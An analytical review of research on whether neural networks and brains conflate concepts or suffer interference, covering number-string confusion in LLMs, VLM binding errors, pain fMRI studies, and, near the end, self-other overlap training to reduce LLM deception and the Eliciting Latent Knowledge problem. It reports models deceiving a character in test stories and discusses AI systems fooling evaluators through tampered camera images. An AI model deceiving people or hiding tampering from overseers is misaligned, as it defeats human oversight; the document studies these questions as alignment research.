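Since there are only two tubes, every wrong answer is the string-like one, and a model that guessed would be wrong half the time. Llama 3.1 8B's error rate is close to that with five digits. The increase in errors from three digits to five is consistent with a bias towards strings, because the numerically closer option now differs from the target in four characters instead of two, but it is also consistent with lower accuracy on long numbers in general. A matched set of questions could distinguish these explanations. For a target of 331, the options 361 and 228 have numerical gaps similar to those of 357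 and 231, but 361 is closer to the target both as a number and as a string.

String similarity alone explained 36% of the variation in GPT-4o's ratings but only 11% in Llama 3.1 70B's, while numerical similarity explained 43% and 78%. Llama chose the wrong tube hundreds of times as often as GPT-4o with three digits and 46 times as often with five, the opposite of what the ratings would suggest. GPT-4o probably interpreted the vague question as partly about how the digits looked and the chemical question as about amounts. When the prompt included int(), the block pattern in its ratings disappeared. Two models can't establish a general rule, but they show that string-like ratings don't imply confusion about quantities.

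The researchers could examine the internal activity of only one model, Llama 3.1 8B. They trained two linear probes on activity recorded while the model rated similarity, one to predict numerical distance and the other to predict edit distance. The predictions had these correlations with the true distances.

| Probe | With numerical distance | With edit distance |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on numerical distance | 0.917 | 0.393 |
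| Trained on edit distance | 0.527 | 0.650 |

So a probe can read numerical distance quite accurately from the activity of the model that did worst in the table of errors, at least when the prompt asks for a rating. Marjieh and colleagues regard the correlation of 0.393 as a sign that string similarity leaks into the numerical reading. Some of that correlation must arise because the two distances are correlated with each other, which even a perfect probe would reproduce. The probe for edit distance separates the two much less well, since it tracks numerical distance nearly as well as it tracks edit distance.

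### What persists in newer models

All six models date from 2024, so we can't infer current models' error rates from theirs. Marjieh and colleagues also left reasoning models, which work through a problem in text before answering, to future research. Later studies have found related errors, but few of these errors look like conflation.

Software version 9.11 comes after version 9.8, but the decimal 9.11 is smaller than 9.8. *Even Heads Fix Odd Errors* (2025) investigates why Llama 3.1 8B sometimes calls 9.11 the bigger number. Its central hypothesis is that the error depends on the prompt's format, and it compares two versions of the same question, one of which begins with "Q:". If changing the format can remove the error, the model can distinguish decimals from version numbers but doesn't always do so.

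Yuchi, Du and Eisner (2026), in *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say*, asked models questions such as whether 5.7 × 10² is larger than 580. The models had no trouble when both numbers used the same notation. With mixed notation, GPT-4.1 was right 94% of the time, while seven open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters were right only 50% to 70%. Yet linear probes could decode the correct answer from the activity of those seven models with 93% to 99% accuracy.

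Some of the wrong answers came from a preference for one position and had nothing to do with numbers or strings. Each prompt included one worked example, and Llama 2 always chose the position that had held the right answer in that example. When the researchers swapped the two numbers in the example, Llama 2 switched to the other position. A researcher who used only one version of the prompt might have mistaken this position preference for a confusion about quantities.

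More worked examples improved every model's answers, and further training on the task raised the average accuracy of the seven open models from 57% to 92%. Two of the seven, which were trained on the outputs of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, scored 58% and 64%. But the prompt made the models answer immediately, so these scores are weak evidence of how such models answer when they reason first.

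*SemVerBench* (2026) tests models on the rules that software uses to compare versions. Under Python's rules, version "2" satisfies the requirement "2.0.*" because missing parts count as zeros. GPT-5.1 got all 26 such cases and close variants wrong, although it handled the standard form correctly. When the researchers stated the rule in the prompt, the errors went away. GPT-5.1 had apparently assumed a wrong rule, just as a child with separate concepts of size and weight can wrongly assume that bigger things are heavier.

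The influence of strings has lasted longest in embedding models. These turn text into a list of numbers, called its embedding, and search engines compare two texts by the cosine between their embeddings. Opitz and Michail (2026), in *Embedding Models Measure in Peculiar Ways*, tested 24 such models on lengths, weights, volumes and times. In the two models they examined most closely, "2.5 meters" was more similar to "7.5 meters" than to "3 meters". The best model ranked the closer of two measurements as more similar in 75% of comparisons, and the average was 68%, where guessing would give 50%. Newer and larger models were not clearly better.

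In 19 of the 24 models, the similarity between two random numbers followed their written form more closely than their value. In the most extreme case, Google's EmbeddingGemma, similarity had a rank correlation of 0.52 with written form and 0.03 with value (1 means identical orderings and 0 means unrelated ones).

The cosine might leave out information that the embeddings contain, so Opitz and Michail trained linear probes to predict the distance between two measurements from the differences between their embeddings. On new measurements, this raised the average accuracy only from 67% to 68%. A more flexible probe might do better. Yuchi and colleagues could read the size of a number almost perfectly from one language model's activity on artificial prompts, so a network can represent quantities well. But a search engine that uses only the cosine would not benefit from information the cosine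 leaves out, and for that use embedding models often fail to treat digits as quantities.

### Telling interference from conflation

Interference can produce the same wrong answer as conflation. Suppose the directions for A and B have an inner product of 0.1, and a model reports A whenever its reading for A exceeds 0.5. One B of strength 1 raises that reading to only 0.1, so the model doesn't report A. Six such Bs raise it to 0.6, and the model wrongly reports A. If the model had merged A with B, a single B would raise the reading to 1, and the model would report A.

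This suggests four things to check.

| | Interference | Conflation |
|---|---|---|
| What else is present | Errors need competing items and stop when each item appears alone | Errors occur even with a single item |
| Context | Cues about which concept is relevant can reduce the errors | Cues have no reliable effect |
| Size | Errors increase gradually with overlap and with the number of competitors | Errors depend mainly on how often A and B need different answers |
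| Stating the distinction | The model can usually apply it | The model can't apply it to new cases |

None of these signs is decisive. Crowded inputs are harder for any system, including one that has merged two concepts. An explicit rule may also let the model answer correctly without having the concept. For example, a model told to compare numbers digit by digit from the left could choose correctly between numbers of equal length without representing their size. Further training is weaker evidence still because, unlike a change to the input alone, it may create a distinction that the model previously lacked.

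The check on competing items is hard to apply to numbers, because the numeral 331 can't be written without its digits. A researcher could write "three hundred and thirty-one" instead, which keeps the value but changes the string. The other checks are evidence against complete conflation in the models Marjieh and colleagues tested. The int() and str() labels changed the ratings in opposite directions, and the error rate ranged from almost zero in GPT-4o to almost half in Llama 3.1 8B. Llama 3.1 8B may come close to conflating numbers with strings in the test-tube task, but a model that is just bad at comparing numbers would produce the same result.

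### Red squares and green circles

The same checks help with a well-known weakness of vision-language models, which answer questions about images or match images with text. They sometimes report a green square in a picture that contains only a red square and a green circle. People make similar mistakes, called illusory conjunctions, when they see a crowded picture too briefly to attend to each object in turn.

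Vaithinathan Aravindan, Jha and Kulkarni (2025), in *Do VLMs Have Bad Eyes?*, blame superposition for these mistakes. They studied CLIP, a model that scores how well a caption fits an image and that many vision-language models use to process images. They recorded the activations of 24,576 of its neurons on 500 artificial pictures, each containing one to five coloured shapes. For each neuron, they counted which colours, shapes and positions appeared in the 30 pictures that activated it most. One neuron responded to circles, squares and the colour pink.

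They also mapped which parts of a picture raised CLIP's score for a caption. In a picture of a red square and a green circle, both objects raised the score for "a green square". They regard this as a failure to connect colour with shape. But each object matches half of the caption, so a system that distinguished the objects perfectly could still give partial credit to both. The map alone doesn't show that CLIP would score this picture higher than one with a green square.

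The researchers then compared how much two features share neurons with how often CLIP's final output is closer to the average for the wrong feature. They found the correlation they expected, but call it weak. A larger problem is that their measure of sharing adds each neuron's affinity for one feature to its affinity for the other. A neuron's affinities for all the features sum to 1. If one neuron responds only to red and another only to squares, the score is 1 + 1 = 2. If both neurons respond equally to red and to squares, it is (½ + ½) + (½ + ½), which is also 2. So the score can't distinguish shared neurons from separate ones, and the correlation provides no real evidence that sharing causes the errors.

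Experiments that vary the picture's contents provide much better evidence. In *Understanding the Limits of Vision Language Models*, Campbell, Rane and colleagues (2024) asked four commercial models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, to find an object among as many as 50 others. All four always found a green circle among red circles, however many there were. When they had to find a green L among red Ls and green Ts, they were right about 90% of the time with five objects and did much worse with more. The models made errors when some of the other objects shared the target's color and others shared its shape, so crowding alone was not enough to cause the errors.

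When the models described whole scenes, their errors increased with the number of sets of three objects in which one pair shares a colour and another pair shares a shape. For example, a model shown a green X, a green triangle and a yellow triangle might wrongly report a yellow X. In another test, GPT-4V named all the features of pairs of objects with 85% accuracy when the pairs were in one image and 100% when they were in separate images. The model was the same in both cases, so it could already distinguish the colours and shapes it had mixed up.

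Campbell and colleagues argue that these mistakes even require separate codes for colour and shape. A model with a dedicated code for every combination, such as "red square", would have no separate colours and shapes to recombine. This seems right, and it means that an illusory conjunction is evidence that the model does not conflate colour with shape, because to report a yellow X that isn't there, it has to take "yellow" from one object and "X" from another.

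A network that keeps two concepts distinct can still lose information about which features belong to the same object. *Formalizing the Binding Problem* (2026) separates information about which features a scene contains from information about which objects it contains. If a layer only added up the features in a scene, a red square with a green circle would produce the same activity as a green square with a red circle. No later layer could then tell the two scenes apart, even though the network wouldn't have merged the concepts of red and square. Similarly, the two-neuron code for size and weight couldn't distinguish a small, heavy cube from a large, light one.

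Savietto, Campbell and colleagues (2026) connect the errors to overlap inside three open models in *The Geometry of Representational Failures in Vision Language Models*. They first measured a direction for each of 36 combinations of colour and shape, using pictures of single objects. Then they asked the models whether a target combination was present in pictures with 2 to 40 objects. Accuracy fell steadily as the closest match among the other objects became more similar to the target. The correlation ranged from −0.90 to −0.97 when the target was present, and from −0.69 to −0.88 when it was absent.

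These correlations are between averages of grouped trials, so they are higher than correlations between single trials would be. A picture with more objects is also more likely to contain a close match to the target, so crowding may contribute. Still, measurements on single objects predicted which crowded pictures would cause trouble, as we would expect from interference.

The same researchers also replaced one colour's direction with another's, which made the models output the new colour in 85% to 96% of trials on real photographs. In a harder test, they tried to turn one coloured shape into another without affecting a third object. This worked in 78% and 75% of trials for two of the models, but in only 36% for the other.

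In *Binding Visual Features Point by Point*, Haputhanthri, Campbell and colleagues (2026) tested whether models improve when they deal with objects one at a time. They trained one copy of Qwen2.5-VL to answer directly and another to list each object's coordinates, colour and shape before answering. The training pictures had at most one target among 50 objects, and the test pictures used combinations of colour and shape that had never been targets in training. Both copies were nearly perfect with one target. With more targets, which should make the task easier, only the copy that listed the objects remained accurate. The direct copy had probably learned a shortcut that worked for its training pictures.

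The training taught the successful copy a new procedure, so this experiment doesn't show what the original model could do. But the copy's success with new combinations suggests that it still represented colours and shapes separately and learned to deal with one object at a time. This result and GPT-4V's improvement when given separate images make interference a much better explanation of the errors than conflation.

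### Interference that recurs across models

Some interference connects concepts that seem to have nothing in common. A note in Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread explains how this can happen between layers. If two layers each store more features than they have dimensions, the weights between them can't connect only the features that belong together. The note describes the extra connections, a side effect of this crowding, as essentially noise that makes the model's predictions worse or at least doesn't improve them.

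In *Signal in the Noise* (ICLR 2026), Gong, Lai and colleagues found that some patterns of interference between features are shared across models rather than accidental to each. They used sparse autoencoders on two small language models, Pythia-70M and GPT-2 Small, to find pairs of features that are unrelated in meaning but interfere with each other. They then changed the prompts or the internal activity and measured how the next-token predictions shifted. Interventions based on patterns common to both models also influenced larger models. The researchers warn that someone could use such patterns to manipulate a model covertly.

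Gong and colleagues suggest that different models converge on an organisation that only partly matches human intuition. A simpler possibility is that the models learned from similar text, because how often features occur together affects how their directions overlap. Some of the pairs may also share a property that nobody has recognised, just as warming a gas and mixing it with another both increase entropy. In either case, the same interference could appear in different models without being useful to any of them.

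When the researchers presented such pairs to the models, the models mostly failed to recognise any association. This doesn't establish that they keep the two concepts apart, because a system that had merged them would also have no beliefs about how they are related. A shift in the next token's probabilities doesn't establish conflation either, because it isn't a mistake about either concept. To test for conflation, a researcher would have to ask ordinary questions about each concept separately, using questions that require different answers for the two, and see whether the model still mixed them up.

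## Pain, empathy and the line between self and other

Brain researchers also have to decide what shared activity means. One group of scientists studied two experiences that nobody mistakes for each other, a burning sensation on the arm and rejection by a romantic partner. The scientists first inferred from overlapping brain activity that the two experiences share a representation, then reanalysed much of the same data and concluded that they mostly don't.

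The evidence comes from functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which uses blood oxygen levels as an indirect sign of neural activity. A scan divides the brain into small blocks called voxels.

### Rejection and physical pain

Naomi Eisenberger and colleagues scanned healthy people while they were being socially excluded. According to *Pain Processing after Social Exclusion and Its Relation to Rejection Sensitivity*, exclusion activated the dorsal anterior cingulate cortex, the anterior insula and part of the prefrontal cortex. These regions are also involved in the distress of physical pain and its control, so the researchers proposed that one network processes both social and physical pain. A later meta-analysis confirmed the result for the anterior insula but not for the dorsal anterior cingulate.

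*Social rejection shares somatosensory representations with physical pain* (2011) studied people who had recently gone through an unwanted break-up. When they looked at a photograph of their ex-partner and thought about the rejection, the regions for distress became active, and so did two regions that support the sensory side of pain.

In 2006, the psychologist Russell Poldrack described the weakness in this kind of argument, which he called reverse inference. Experiments show that pain activates a region, but inferring pain from activity in the region runs the argument backwards. By Bayes' rule,

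P(pain | active) = P(active | pain) × P(pain) / P(active).

Suppose a region is active in 90% of experiments that cause pain and 30% of those that don't. If half of all experiments caused pain, the probability of pain given activity in the region would be 75%. If only one in ten caused pain, it would be 25%.

Activity in the regions from the rejection studies is especially poor evidence by this standard. *Somatic and vicarious pain are represented by dissociable multivariate brain patterns* (Krishnan, Woo and colleagues, 2016) cites a survey of more than 3,500 imaging studies in which the anterior insula and the dorsal cingulate were among the regions most often active, whatever the task. Parts of the dorsal cingulate that respond to pain can become active in people born unable to feel it. Another analysis of the same collection of studies did link the dorsal cingulate to pain in particular.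 But a region can be more active for pain on average and still respond to so many other things that its activity doesn't identify pain.

### Two patterns in one region

In *Separate neural representations for physical pain and social rejection*, Woo, Koban and colleagues (2014) looked for differences in the pattern of activity across voxels instead of asking which regions were active. Their 60 participants had all recently been through a break-up. On some trials, they saw a photograph of their ex-partner or of a close friend for 15 seconds. On others, they felt painful heat or harmless warmth on the forearm. They rated the painful heat and the ex-partner's photograph about equally unpleasant.

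The researchers trained one linear classifier to recognise pain and another to recognise rejection. They tested each on people left out of its training data. For each person, they checked which of two conditions produced brain activity that better matched the classifier's pattern, so guessing would be right half the time.

| Conditions to tell apart | Pain classifier | Rejection classifier |
|---|---|---|
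| Painful heat and ex-partner | 100% | 88% |
| Painful heat and warmth | 92% | 59% |
| Ex-partner and friend | 59% | 80% |

The two scores of 59% were not significantly better than guessing, although an analysis of 59 people could have missed a weak effect. The weights of the two classifiers were almost uncorrelated (−0.04).

This test favours separation because the pain classifier was trained to distinguish heat from everything else, including the ex-partner condition, and features shared by pain and rejection could not help it do so. A fairer test is to train one classifier only on heat against warmth and the other only on ex-partner against friend. When Woo and colleagues did this within part of the dorsal cingulate, the classifiers were 85% and 71% accurate on their own conditions and about 50% accurate on each other's. They had chosen that part because it separated the two well in an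 earlier analysis, so these figures may overstate the separation.

Woo and colleagues call this result separate modifiability and use it to rule out explanations based on a single process. For example, the two patterns can't both register only salience, meaning how strongly something demands attention. If they did, rejection would have to be less salient than pain, because the pain pattern doesn't respond to rejection, and also more salient than pain, because the rejection pattern doesn't respond to pain.

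Woo and colleagues did find regions where a classifier trained on one experience worked on the other, including the striatum and the junction of the temporal and parietal lobes. None of these is a core region for pain. They suggest that these regions are involved in memory, motivation or thinking about other people.

Forty of the participants had already provided data for the 2011 paper on rejection, by several of the same researchers. Woo and colleagues say openly that they now interpret those data differently, and that the finer analysis, rather than the 20 additional people, changed the conclusion. Discover's *Social Pain, Physical Pain* praised them for this, and mentioned that a blogger had objected in 2012 that the shared regions are active in many situations.

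Each voxel combines the signals of many neurons, so two experiences can produce matching patterns even if the neurons respond to them differently. Reliably different patterns are more informative, because they can arise only if the underlying neural activity differs.

### One's own pain and other people's

Many researchers have similarly claimed that empathy involves understanding another person's pain by partly reproducing it in the circuits for our own. The evidence was again shared activity in the dorsal cingulate and the anterior insula.

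Krishnan and colleagues tested this with 28 people. In one condition, participants felt heat of 46, 47 or 48°C on the forearm or foot. In the other, they looked at pictures of injured hands and feet and imagined the injuries happening to their own bodies, which should make the two conditions as similar as possible. After each trial, they rated how intense the pain was.

For felt pain, the researchers used a pattern developed in earlier studies. For observed pain, they trained a new pattern to predict the ratings and tested it on people left out of the training. The table shows how often each pattern correctly distinguished the highest level from the lowest.

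| Levels to tell apart | Felt-pain pattern | Observed-pain pattern |
|---|---|---|
| High and low heat | 100% | 64% |
| High and low observed pain | 32% | 100% |

With 28 people, neither 64% nor 32% differs significantly from guessing. A second group of 15 people received electric shocks and saw pictures of others in pain. The felt-pain pattern responded more to the shocks in all 15, and the observed-pain pattern responded more to the pictures in 11. The second result is weaker support, though this group was not told to imagine the injuries as their own.

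Felt and observed pain also differed in where the brain represented which body part was hurt. Classifiers could tell arm or hand from foot with 93% accuracy in both conditions. They relied on the regions that map touch on the body for felt pain, and on other regions for observed pain, including part of the prefrontal cortex involved in thinking about other minds.

The evidence from inside the disputed regions is less convincing. A classifier confined to the dorsal cingulate could tell high from low observed pain only 57% of the time, which is no better than chance. Because it had not learned to recognise observed pain, its failure on felt pain is uninformative. A classifier confined to the anterior insula did somewhat better, at 71%. Krishnan and colleagues conclude that observed pain depends on activity spread across many regions. They may be right, but this means their strongest results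 come from the whole brain.

### What the two kinds of pain may still share

Krishnan and colleagues acknowledge that their method isn't the most sensitive way to find a shared component. Training a single classifier on both kinds of pain would be more sensitive. Earlier studies had reported shared patterns in the insula and the cingulate, but those patterns also responded to disgust and unfair treatment, so they probably reflect unpleasantness in general.

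Defenders of a shared component can also point to interventions, which could in principle be better evidence than any correlation. According to *Individual differences in vicarious pain as a shift in the self–other boundary*, drugs that block the brain's opioid receptors change its responses to both felt and observed pain. Placebos given for one's own pain can also reduce the distress of watching someone else's. But an opioid drug acts throughout the brain. Using one to change both responses is like swapping a direction that carries a country's identity in a model, which changes the answers about both the country's capital and its largest city. Woo and colleagues made a similar point about rejection, arguing that opioids may regulate stress of any kind.

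Zhou, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Empathic pain evoked by sensory and emotional-communicative cues*, compared pictures of injured limbs and pained faces, and found both a common representation and separate ones. This supports a shared component within empathy, but both conditions involve someone else's pain, so the comparison doesn't show whether that component is also present when people feel pain themselves.

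Most plausibly, felt and observed pain have separate representations, plus some common response to unpleasant things. None of these findings is a reason to think that people conflate the experiences. When participants in the break-up study described their thoughts about their ex-partner, 40% of the negative emotion words they used were for sadness and 10% were for pain.

### Neurons that respond to combinations

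Recordings from single neurons in monkeys show how separate patterns can exist in the same tissue. Many neurons in the prefrontal cortex respond to a combination of variables, such as what the animal sees and which task it is doing. Rigotti and colleagues called this mixed selectivity in a 2013 study. *Distributed processing of color and form in the visual cortex* describes an experiment in which colour, motion and the monkey's choice were mixed in single neurons but could be separated across the population.

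Mixing can even make a distinction easier to read. Suppose a monkey must press left for a circle and right for a square in one task, and the reverse in a second. Let x be 1 for a circle and −1 for a square, and let y be 1 for the first task and −1 for the second. The correct answer is left when xy is 1 and right when it is −1.

If one neuron carries x and another carries y, a linear reader computes ax + by + c. Its scores for the two "left" cases, a + b + c and −a − b + c, add up to 2c. So do its scores for the two "right" cases, a − b + c and −a + b + c. The "left" scores should be positive and the "right" scores negative, so no choice of a, b and c works. Replacing the neurons with ones that carry x + y and x − y doesn't help, because these are also weighted sums of x and y. Adding a neuron that responds to the product xy solves the problem.

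The mixture therefore has to be nonlinear. According to *Neural population coding*, nonlinear mixtures spread the conditions out across more dimensions, so a later area can separate them with a weighted sum. The third neuron in the earlier code for size and weight did this, since its activation was half the product of the other two neurons' activations. *New insights on single-neuron selectivity in the era of population-level approaches* reports that experimenters have found little purely linear mixing.

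Learning can reduce this mixing in the brain. In *Learning shapes neural geometry in the primate prefrontal cortex*, activity started out high-dimensional and randomly mixed, and became simpler and more structured as monkeys learned a task over several days. The simpler code supported applying the rule to new images, but it could support somewhat fewer other distinctions. So a decrease in mixing isn't by itself a sign that an animal has started to distinguish two concepts.

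### Training a model to represent Bob as itself

In *Towards Safe and Honest AI Agents with Neural Self-Other Overlap*, Carauleanu, Vaiana and colleagues (2024) deliberately created the kind of overlap that researchers in the cases above had found and tried to interpret. They were inspired by studies that found more overlap between responses to one's own and others' distress in unusually altruistic people, and less in people with psychopathic traits. They reasoned that a model might deceive others less if it represented them more like itself.

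Their method uses pairs of prompts. In one, "you" plan to steal an item and have to suggest a room to yourself. In the other, Bob plans to steal it and you have to suggest a room to Bob. The model processes both, and training reduces the average squared difference between the two sets of activations at the output of one attention layer:

D = (1/n) × the sum of (self activation − other activation)² over all n activations.

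If the activations were (1, 2) for "you" and (1, 0) for Bob, D would be (0 + 4)/2 = 2. No part of this objective rewards an honest answer.

To measure deception, the researchers gave the model a story in which it was in a house with a burglar called Bob. One room held a cheap item and the other held an expensive one. In the story, only the model knew which room held which item, and it wanted the expensive one for itself. Bob then asked where the expensive item was, and the researchers counted the model as deceptive if it recommended the room with the cheap item. They trained each of three models five times and tested each trained version on 250 versions of the story.

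| | Mistral 7B | Gemma 2 27B | CalmeRys 78B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deceptive answers before training | 73.6% | 100% | 100% |
| With a request to be honest to Bob | 73.2% | 100% | 100% |
| After overlap training | 17.3% | 9.4% | 2.7% |
| General ability (MT-Bench), before and after | 7.26, 7.3 | 8.81, 8.40 | 8.96, 8.5 |

The effect often carried over to other stories. In a treasure hunt, Gemma and CalmeRys went from almost always deceiving Bob to never doing so, but Mistral still deceived Bob in 99.7% of cases. We can also learn little from Mistral's results on seven of the smaller variations, because across them it was deceptive 57% of the time before training, hardly more than if it had picked rooms at random.

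A more serious problem is that the honest answer is always the room with the desirable thing in it, whether a valuable item, a treasure or the key to an escape room. A model that had learned to name that room would get a perfect score for honesty. A test in which Bob asks where the cheap item is could rule this out. The experiment also lacks a control for the training itself, such as training that makes the activity for Bob more like the activity for Alice. Woo and colleagues used warmth and photographs of friends as controls.

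Carauleanu and colleagues also trained a simple simulated agent that could lure another agent into a trap. They defined "self" as the agent's activity when the other was out of sight, and "other" as its activity when the other was nearby. Average overlap between the two distinguished honest agents from deceptive ones with 94% accuracy over a few hundred episodes and 100% over more. This is not very surprising, because the honest agent went straight to its goal whether or not the other agent was nearby, so its activity would be expected to change little. An honest agent that swerved to avoid a collision would also show low overlap.

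### Whether the model confuses itself with Bob

Carauleanu and colleagues recognised that their method might erase distinctions the model needs. For example, a model that can't tell itself from its user might respond to a request for a sandwich by making one for itself. They therefore tested the models on a story in which the model finds an object in one room and its friend Bob finds the same kind of object in another. A game show host asks where Bob thinks the object is. After training, Mistral and Gemma answered correctly every time, while CalmeRys's accuracy fell from 100% to 95.2%.

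A model that had completely merged itself with Bob would have no basis for choosing between the rooms and should be right about half the time, so the result is good evidence against complete conflation in this story. But the story is easy, because a model can answer by finding the room mentioned next to Bob's name and because Bob's belief is true. It would be harder to say where Bob thinks an object is after someone has moved it without his knowledge.

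The burglary scenario is the best place to look for confusion, because the training prompts concern stealing. In that scenario, the model has information about what is in each room that Bob lacks, so a researcher could ask the trained model what Bob knows. One of its published answers is slightly worrying. The model recommended the room with the gaming computer because the computer was "likely to be in the room where it is used the most", although the prompt had stated the computer's location. The model may have confused its own information with Bob's, or it may have given a bad reason.

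The internal measurements also suggest that the merger was incomplete. The average squared difference between self and other across the neuron layers fell by 27% in Mistral and 47% in CalmeRys. In Gemma it didn't change, although it fell by about 30% in the attention layers. Even if the activity had matched perfectly at the trained layer's output, the running total that bypasses the layer could still have carried the difference between "you" and "Bob". CalmeRys had the largest fall in the neuron layers and was the only model to make mistakes about Bob's perspective. With only three models, this could easily be a coincidence, but it is what we would expect if stronger overlap training began to cause confusion.

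Training probes before and after overlap training would be the equivalent of the pattern analyses in the brain. Probes can read a story character's beliefs separately from those of an all-seeing observer. However, *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, reports that representations of other people's beliefs are more fragile than those of the observer's beliefs and change with irrelevant details of the prompt. Carauleanu and colleagues did not test whether Mistral could still represent both kinds of belief after their training.

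The evidence on the trained models is thinner than the evidence on pain. For pain, researchers showed that separate readouts exist within the overlapping regions, and nobody doubted that people distinguish their own pain from someone else's. For the language models, we have one easy behavioural test and a measure of overlap, which can't settle whether the models conflate self and other. If the deceptive answers did fall because of the overlap, the models may merge themselves with Bob in a limited way that most people would consider useful, treating the two alike when recommending a room but differently when reporting what Bob thinks.

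*Artificial Empathy* (2026) calls the method primarily intuition-driven and points out that it depends on correctly identifying which activity represents the self and which represents others. The objection is fair because prompts that differ in "you" and "Bob" also differ in grammar and in how familiar the wording is. *VALCON* (2026) adapted the method to make models apply the same values when they write an answer as when they judge one. It raised accuracy over ordinary fine-tuning by 5.1 points in Qwen3-0.6B, 18.3 in Qwen3-1.7B and 3.7 in Llama 3 8B. The gains over another training objective were 19.4, 0.3 and 3.4 points for the same models. *VALCON* therefore describes the added benefit as dependent on the model, and its experiments concern consistency rather than deception.

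Critics also doubt that overlap would last in a system that keeps learning. Suppose a system gives "I am about to eat a cookie" a value of 10 and, because of overlap, gives "Joe is about to eat a cookie" a value of 2. Joe eats the cookie and the system receives no reward. If it corrects half of its error each time, the value it gives to Joe's cookie falls to 1, then to 0.5, and soon approaches zero. A defender of the approach accepted that this incentive exists but expected others to outweigh it, and both sides suspected that the human brain has some mechanism that keeps empathy from being unlearned. In the experiment with simulated agents, overlap training reduced deception even while the agent still earned rewards for deceiving. The language models received no competing reward, so their results don't show whether the overlap would survive one.

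## What conflation would mean for translating an AI's knowledge into human terms

People who want to learn something from an AI system often can't check its answers. They then depend on the system having the distinction they are asking about and on someone translating it correctly.

### The diamond in the vault

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report for the Alignment Research Center, illustrates the problem through an AI system that protects a diamond by operating a vault whose machinery is too complicated for its owners to understand. The system's core is a predictor, a network that takes video from the vault's camera and a possible sequence of actions, and predicts the video that would follow. People judge which predicted videos look good, and the system carries out the corresponding actions.

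Some sequences of actions end with the diamond gone and a fake picture of it in front of the camera. The system might choose one of these because the predicted video looks perfect. Christiano and colleagues therefore consider adding a reporter, a second output that reads the predictor's internal activity and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" People can train the reporter only on situations they understand well enough to label. Eliciting latent knowledge, or ELK, is the problem of getting the reporter to answer from the information in the predictor's internal activity, even when nobody can check the answer.

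At least two kinds of reporter would score perfectly in training. A direct translator converts the predictor's internal state into human concepts and reads off the answer. A human simulator works out what a person watching the predicted video would conclude. Their answers differ only when the tampering is too good for people to notice, which never happens in the training examples. If the labels contain mistakes, training favours the simulator because it reproduces those mistakes.

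Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) formalized this worry in a theorem in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. If training doesn't favor any optimal system over another, and the evaluator makes no mistakes during training but would make some elsewhere, training may produce a system that simulates the evaluator. If the evaluator makes mistakes during training that a system can learn to predict, every optimal system simulates the evaluator. The title is stronger than the theorem, which doesn't show how often training would go wrong or rule out methods that select systems by their internal activity.

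The theorem also assumes that the system and its questioners divide the world into the same variables. Friedl and colleagues acknowledge that without this assumption it is unclear what an honest answer would be. Christiano and colleagues use "ontology identification" for the special case of ELK in which the AI makes predictions from a probabilistic model that corresponds in some way to the human one. The main task is then to find the correspondence. They didn't know whether ontology identification made up 50% or 5% of the remaining difficulty of ELK. *ARC's first technical report*, the Alignment Research Center's announcement of their work, describes mapping between the two models as the core difficulty.

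A reporter can fail because it ignores a distinction the predictor makes, or because the predictor doesn't make that distinction. Training the reporter better can fix only the first problem.

### Four kinds of night

Suppose that 1,000 nights in a vault end as follows. The numbers are invented.

| Diamond | Camera image | Nights |
|---|---|---|
| Present | Shows the diamond | 900 |
| Present | Doesn't show it | 20 |
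| Absent | Shows the diamond | 10 |
| Absent | Doesn't show it | 70 |

An AI that only has to predict the final image needs to distinguish only "shown" from "not shown". Its last layers can have the same activity on the 10 nights of successful tampering as on the 900 nights when all is well. If they do, no reporter that reads those layers can tell the two kinds of night apart. Its best strategy is to answer "present" when the image shows the diamond and "absent" when it doesn't. It will be right on 970 of 1,000 nights, but wrong on every night of successful tampering.

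A person who saw only the image would give the same answers, so for this AI the human simulator and the best possible translator are the same. Friedl and colleagues count an answer as honest if it gives the value to which the system assigns the highest probability. By that standard, "present" is an honest answer on the ten nights of tampering, because the odds given the image are 90 to 1 in its favor. A researcher who discovered the errors might blame the reporter for simulating people, but the predictor had already lost the distinction that the reporter needed.

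Suppose the AI must also predict what a scale under the pedestal will read the next morning. Each of the four states leads to a different combination of image and weight, so an AI that always predicts both correctly must distinguish all four, and a suitable reporter could be right every night.

The two features could still be distinguished if the model stored both in a single number. For example, if each feature is 0 or 1, then 2 × (diamond present) + (image shows diamond) has a different value for each of the four combinations.

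The scale doesn't force the AI to have the concept of a diamond, however. If a thief leaves a glass copy of the same weight, the image and the reading are the same as if the diamond were there, and the AI can merge the two cases. In general, let Y stand for everything the AI has to predict. It can merge two states s and t at no cost if

P(Y | s, a) = P(Y | t, a)

for every sequence of actions a that it might have to consider. Giving it more to predict reduces the number of such pairs, but an excellent record doesn't show that none of the remaining pairs matters to people.

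### When a human question has a faithful answer

Grouping the states of the world for which an AI's internal activity is the same shows which questions that activity can settle. A question has a faithful answer in a group if the correct answer is the same for every state in that group. The table compares four possible ontologies with the human one, which has the four states above.

| The AI's distinctions | Example | Can its state settle whether the diamond is there? | What a reporter has to do |
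|---|---|---|---|
| Same as ours | The four states | Yes | Find which activity stands for which state |
| Finer | The position of every atom | Yes, where our concept gives a clear verdict | Ignore differences that don't affect the answer |
| Coarser | "Shown" and "not shown" | No | Give the odds, or answer that the AI can't tell |
| Cross-cutting | "Image accurate" and several kinds of inaccurate image | No, but it can settle whether the image is accurate | Check each question separately |

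Christiano and colleagues describe a predictor with a finer ontology than ours. It records what is at every point in space, while people think in terms of "inside the vault", "in a robber's pack" and "out of the country". The reporter can search the points for the diamond and convert its position into one of these labels. The human concept is the merged one in this case, because "inside the vault" covers many arrangements that the AI distinguishes. The merging is harmless as long as the differences don't matter to the person asking.

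Conflation becomes a problem when a single human concept covers cases that need different answers. Suppose a member of the Florentine Academy, who has one concept for heat and temperature, asks an AI that understands modern physics whether ice gains heat as it melts. Melting ice gains heat but its temperature stays the same, so the reporter should explain that there are two questions. Christiano and colleagues avoid such cases by considering only straightforward ones. For example, quickly replacing the diamond with a fake is clearly robbery, but replacing its atoms one by one with other carbon atoms over many years may not be.

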